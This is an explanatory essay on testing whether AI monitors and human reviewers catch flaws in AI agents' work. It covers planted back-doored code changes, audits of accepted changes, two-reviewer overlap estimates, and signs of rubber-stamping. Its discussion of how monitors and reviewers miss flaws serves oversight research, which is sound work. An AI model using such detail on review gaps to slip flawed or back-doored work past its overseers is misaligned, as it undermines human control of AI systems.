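*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026) proposes that companies developing AI agents plant deliberate flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, across all the work those agents do inside the company. The companies would then report the share that neither AI monitors nor staff caught. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

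This share measures how well the whole system works, but not how well people review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws and its monitors flag 70 of them. Reviewers see 20 of those and catch 16. The system has missed 84% of the flaws, although the reviewers caught 80% of the ones they saw. Even perfect reviewers would have reduced the overall miss rate only to 80%. A company should therefore publish the count at each stage.

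Pistillo and colleagues also suggest planting flawed AI proposals for decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to deploy a model, and reporting how many of the proposals staff override. They acknowledge that such tests probably overstate how well people detect real problems. The tests would also need to include sound proposals.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) made a similar suggestion that August in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They call planted errors "canaries" and propose that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They consider a miss direct evidence of degraded judgement, but a single miss isn't enough to show that, because a reviewer who catches 80% of flaws when fully alert will still miss one in five. An organisation would need to see a reviewer's catch rate fall below its usual level before blaming fatigue.

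Neither paper reports results from using its proposals. Apollo Research has planted failures in records of real agent activity to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

The Houston centre is unusual in publishing its results. TSA keeps its target score for projected images secret, and the results of its covert tests are classified. TSA's internal records were also incomplete, and GAO found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no projection data in 2013, partly because new X-ray machines had software problems. GAO later reported that TSA issued new data-collection rules in October 2016.

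### Auditing real decisions

An organisation can also check decisions that reviewers have already made. This removes the need to disguise test cases as real work and doesn't change the share of flawed outputs that reviewers see, but somebody has to work out the right answers afterwards.

Suppose the shop's programmers accept 9,900 changes and reject 100. Experts re-examine a random 500 of the accepted changes and find that five (1%) are flawed, which suggests about 99 flawed changes among the 9,900. They also re-examine every rejected change and find that 80 of the rejections were right. The estimated catch rate is 80 ÷ (80 + 99), or about 45%. The estimated false-rejection rate is 20 ÷ (20 + 9,801), or about 0.2%.

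The catch rate is very uncertain because it depends on only five flawed changes. The 95% interval for misses runs from about 42 to 230, so the catch rate could be from 26% to 65%. Auditing 2,000 accepted changes and finding 20 flawed would narrow that range to between 34% and 56%.

The shop can get more from the same effort by auditing risky changes more often, provided it weights the results. Suppose 900 of the accepted changes affect payments and 9,000 don't. Experts audit 300 from each group and find six flawed changes in the payment sample and two in the other. The payment sample covers a third of its group, so its six flaws represent an estimated 18 in the group. The other sample covers a thirtieth, so its two represent 60. The estimated total is 78 missed flaws. Without weighting, applying the combined rate of 8 in 600 to all 9,900 changes would give 132.

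Many organisations check only rejections, because a rejected author complains or a manager has to approve the rework. At the shop, this would show that 80% of rejections were right. Programmers with that record might have caught every flaw or only a small fraction of them. Adding the flaws that customers report can still overstate the catch rate. If customers notice only 10 of the 99 missed flaws, the rate appears to be 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, instead of 45%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, because whether anyone checks a case depends on the first verdict.

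Auditors shouldn't know whether the programmer accepted or rejected a change. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) argues that a second examiner who knows the first one's conclusion tends to reinforce errors instead of catching them. The Houston centre hides the first examiner's conclusion in some firearms cases, and the two examiners initially disagreed in eight of 40. To hide the programmers' verdicts, the shop can mix accepted and rejected changes in each audit and remove the programmers' comments. Auditors also miss flaws. If they find only 80% of them, the estimate of 99 misses should be about 124.

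### Estimating misses from two reviewers

When two people review the same changes independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose that the first finds 60 real flaws, the second finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 40 of the second's 50, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If 60 flaws are 80% of the total, there are 75. In general:

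estimated total = (flaws found by the first × flaws found by the second) ÷ flaws found by both

The two reviewers found 70 different flaws between them, so they probably missed about five. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Experts must first confirm that each reported flaw is real, because false rejections would distort the counts.

The method assumes that each reviewer is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the other found it. This is rarely quite true, since some flaws are easy for everyone. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and each reviewer catches 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each finds 50, and they have about 41 in common (50 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.01). The formula therefore gives a total of 61 flaws and a catch rate of 82%, when there are actually 100 flaws and each reviewer caught 50% of them.

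Reviewers who talk to each other or use the same AI helper will also find too many of the same flaws, which makes the estimate of missed flaws too low. If they divide the work, so that one concentrates on refunds and the other on security, their findings will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. Estimating separately for easy and hard kinds of flaw reduces the error, but flaws that neither reviewer could recognise will never show up in the overlap. The shop should treat the estimate as a likely minimum unless it has reason to think the reviewers divided the work.

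### Approval rates, override rates and review time

Managers often look for rubber-stamping, or approval without real review, in figures that their software already collects. A high approval rate is the obvious warning sign, but it also depends on how good the AI is. Each of these programmers approves 98% of changes:

| | Flaw share | Catch rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every flaw | 2% | 100% | 0% |
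| Rejects 2% at random | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Misses most flaws | 10% | 20% | 0% |

The override rate, or how often reviewers disagree with the AI, has the same weakness. It falls when reviewers stop paying attention, but also when the AI improves. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, because a programmer could meet it by rejecting good changes.

Review time is ambiguous as well. An approval of a 400-line change after three seconds is strong evidence that nobody read it, though the change may still be sound. Less extreme times are weak evidence, because programmers get faster as they learn the code, and a change can stay open on the screen while they have lunch. Long delays may also reflect a backlog. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take years.

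Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at patterns instead of single figures. Examples include review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, review times that don't rise when the work gets more complex, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These patterns are only reasons to look more closely. If the shop notices one, it can audit more of the programmer's recent approvals or plant a few more test cases, since both methods compare verdicts with known answers.

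### Consent and consequences for individuals

Reviewers should know that their employer plants test cases, even if they don't know which ones. The airport officers in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the system monitored them, and the Houston analysts know about their programme. The employer should also explain what it records, who can see the results and how long it keeps them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use data meant to support oversight to evaluate reviewers' performance.

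The European Union and TSA both require extra training for airport officers who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise officers for their results. With few planted cases, passing depends largely on luck. Suppose the shop requires programmers to catch seven out of ten planted flaws. About 12% of those whose true catch rate is 80% would fail, while 38% of those whose true rate is 60% would pass.

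Reviewers also have to get planted cases of comparable difficulty. A programmer who reviews payment code may get subtler planted bugs than one who reviews banners, so the shop should draw cases at random from a common pool or compare people only within the same kind of work. It should allow time for planted cases when it sets workloads, and any penalties should cover false rejections as well as misses.

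The safest use of early results is to improve the review screen, the workload or the whole team's training. Before a result counts against anyone, that person should be able to see the case and challenge the reference answer. At the Houston centre, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a planted sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because staff had contaminated the sample while preparing it.
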